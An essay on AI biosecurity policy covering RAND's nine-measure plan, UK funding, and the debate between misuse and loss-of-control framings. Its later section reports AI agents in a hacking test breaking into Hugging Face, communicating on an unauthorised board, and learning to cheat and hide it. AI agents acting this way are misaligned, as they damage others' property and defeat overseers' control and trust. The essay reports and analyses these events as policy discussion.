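People who study AI-enabled bioweapons full time might be expected to make the firmest demands for limits on AI models. In August 2026 RAND (2026) published a plan by Guerra, who now works there, and five colleagues. It contains nine measures:

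- three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including through safeguards for open models and special access programmes for sensitive systems;
- one expands checks on products and customers, to keep attackers from getting biological materials;
- two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs;
- three deter attacks through early warning, tracing the attacker and responding quickly to an outbreak.

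About four of the nine would directly affect AI developers. If a law required the safeguards before release, they would count as frontier limits. But the plan's summary includes no capability cap or pause. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra describes the goal as "managed access and not blanket prohibitions".

The misuse version of the bioweapon argument is strongest for open-weight models. Guerra's team tested several and found that they were nearly as capable as frontier models and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. She doubts that anyone will ever make safeguards that users can't remove. Even so, she calls open-weight models a central part of the AI ecosystem and does not ask for a ban on releasing them.

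The plan addresses events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Guerra puts confirmed deaths from COVID-19 at about 7 million, and ten times that is about 70 million, which is within the range of estimates she gives for the 1918 influenza. The plan combines several layers of defence because different attackers require different defences. Losing access to information or materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state with a weapons programme can work around model safeguards and is more likely to fear getting caught. Guerra told Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

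Guerra sorts the risks into three kinds: AI could help people acquire biological weapons, get past controls on materials, or design agents unlike any in nature. All three involve a human attacker. A biosecurity team can reasonably leave loss of control to others, but a government could adopt all nine measures and still have no policy on it.

Some measures against human misuse would also help against an AI acting on its own. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains why RAND wants to combine warning signs from different sources. Someone might question several AI models, approach several DNA suppliers and buy materials from several other companies, each of which would see only ambiguous evidence. An AI agent that tried to assemble a pathogen would leave similar traces. A system built to find terrorists could therefore catch it, as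 long as investigators didn't dismiss the orders because no suspicious person had placed them.

Raj Panjabi, the top biosecurity official in Biden's White House, wants governments to decide in advance which events should trigger which actions. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, recalls a night in 2023 when bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. He advised against alerting the president at once, because his team had already agreed to look for sustained spread between people.

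Panjabi proposes three triggers for new measures on AI. The first is evidence that a person without advanced training has used AI to solve problems that used to need an expert's judgement, which would call for independent tests of models before release. The second is a dangerous AI-generated sequence turning up at a DNA supplier or an automated laboratory, which would call for ways to trace such designs. The third is proof that AI has greatly reduced the need for hands-on experience, which would call for wider screening of DNA orders and laboratories. Only the tests would limit frontier models, and Panjabi rightly says that voluntary disclosures by companies can't replace them.

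Britain's latest response to biological risk uses AI as a defence. In October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. The official text, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, says the lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Hindustan Times reports that the lab also aims to ensure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but the initial tasks include no restriction on models. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, mainly in credits for using their own models. The lab may save many lives in the next pandemic, natural or not. It also gives the government a reason to want more capable models and a good relationship with the companies that sell them.

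According to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, the package that included the lab also gave the AI Security Institute an extra £120 million, more than the government's own contribution to the lab. Another £130 million went to cyber defence.

### The problem with trusted hands

Some people who fear loss of control object to framing the danger as misuse by terrorists, because that framing implies that a powerful model is safe as long as only responsible people can use it. They argue that a system that pursues goals nobody intended is dangerous whoever owns it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of stopping development, make this point in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On this view, restricting access is harmful as well as insufficient, because it lets a company build a dangerous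 capability, give it to approved customers, and call the result safe.

Policy has moved in this direction. Guerra wants governments to define legitimate users precisely and then give them the most powerful tools they need. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic opened more of its models' biological capabilities to vetted scientists in September 2026, after reducing the number of harmless biology questions its filters blocked. The British lab will receive "trusted access" to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

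Supporters of restricted access can reply that it gives developers more time. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor, fix or withdraw it, and protecting the model from theft also keeps it away from people who would be more careless with it. A developer would need the same measures to contain a system that did not follow instructions. The possibility that trusted people might also lose control of a model is a poor reason to let everybody download it.

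That is a good reason to restrict access, but it doesn't show that restricting access is enough. The objectors are right that access rules can't keep a model under its owner's control. There is less support for their claim that these rules give governments an excuse to neglect control. The British government announced funding for both at the same time, and there is no obvious case of an official citing vetted access as a reason to reject a rule about loss of control.

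### The agents of 2026

The objection about trusted hands gained a concrete example in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. No terrorist was involved, and OpenAI is one of the few companies that might expect to be on anyone's list of trusted users.

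In November an essay in Breakthrough Journal argued, contrary to the narrowing hypothesis, that such incidents had led people to fear independent machines and diverted attention from the more obvious danger of people misusing AI. Its two authors, who have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Training had rewarded cheating that went unnoticed, so the agents learned to cheat and to hide it. The testers then set them impossible tasks in a badly secured environment, with OpenAI's usual commercial safeguards switched off.

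Part of the essay's case is very persuasive, because extinction is a poor standard for deciding what to prevent. The essay cites a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few warheads, although hundreds of millions or even billions of people could die. A government can require better containment without settling whether machines have desires. Kaelber, a bioengineer, similarly calls for a "less flashy middle path" between predictions of a civilisation-ending supervirus and the claim that AI adds nothing. Kaelber thinks the near-term danger resembles that of natural pandemics, and that the most important defence is therefore the ability to counter known viruses.

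The essay is less convincing about loss of control. It calls the idea of misalignment incoherent because people apply it both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that breaks instructions by hacking a website. Some people do use the word that loosely, but the ordinary distinction between misuse and loss of control covers both examples. That distinction depends on what the people responsible intended, regardless of what happens inside the model, so the attack on Hugging Face counts as loss of control because OpenAI did not intend it.

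The explanation isn't very reassuring either. Safety researchers had long warned that training might reward a system for hiding its failures, so an explanation in which this happened supports them. The essay also compares such tests to test flights that push an aircraft to its limits. That comparison doesn't hold when a test damages somebody else's property, which is roughly what happened to Hugging Face.

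Specialists had been paying more attention to loss of control before the break-in. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that it was also getting more attention from policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a list of international research priorities published in July, has a section on assessing loss-of-control risk and a chapter on controlling AI systems. If the bioweapon argument had narrowed the agenda in 2023, the effect had worn off by then, at least among researchers.

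The break-in added an event that people outside the field could understand. Calls to slow down also reached a wider audience that year, including a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His three steps were to put outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and seek cooperation between governments. Sam Altman agreed with him about pacing the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. None of the three steps is specific to biology, and evaluators inside a company could look for a disobedient agent as easily as for a model that helps terrorists.

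Amodei returned to biology later that month, when he urged the UN Security Council to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already covers such weapons, so governments could easily accept the request, and it would not by itself slow any AI company. In 2023 he had used biology to introduce senators to the whole subject of AI risk. By 2026 the case for urgency rested on the agents, and biology was mainly useful as something rival governments could agree on.

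The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed a week later had a similar mixture. It included provisions for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards, and covered biosecurity among other risks. Panjabi complains that it lets the companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on. This gap matters as much when an AI agent disobeys instructions as when a model gives a dangerous answer about a virus.

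News coverage mixed the two dangers more freely than the policies did. In September, *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) listed four threats: bioterrorism, cyberattacks, weapons and disinformation. Despite its title, most of its examples involve people directing the AI, mainly criminals, soldiers and terrorists. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also covered both dangers but discussed their remedies separately, with kill switches for rogue agents and RAND's nine measures for people trying to make bioweapons.
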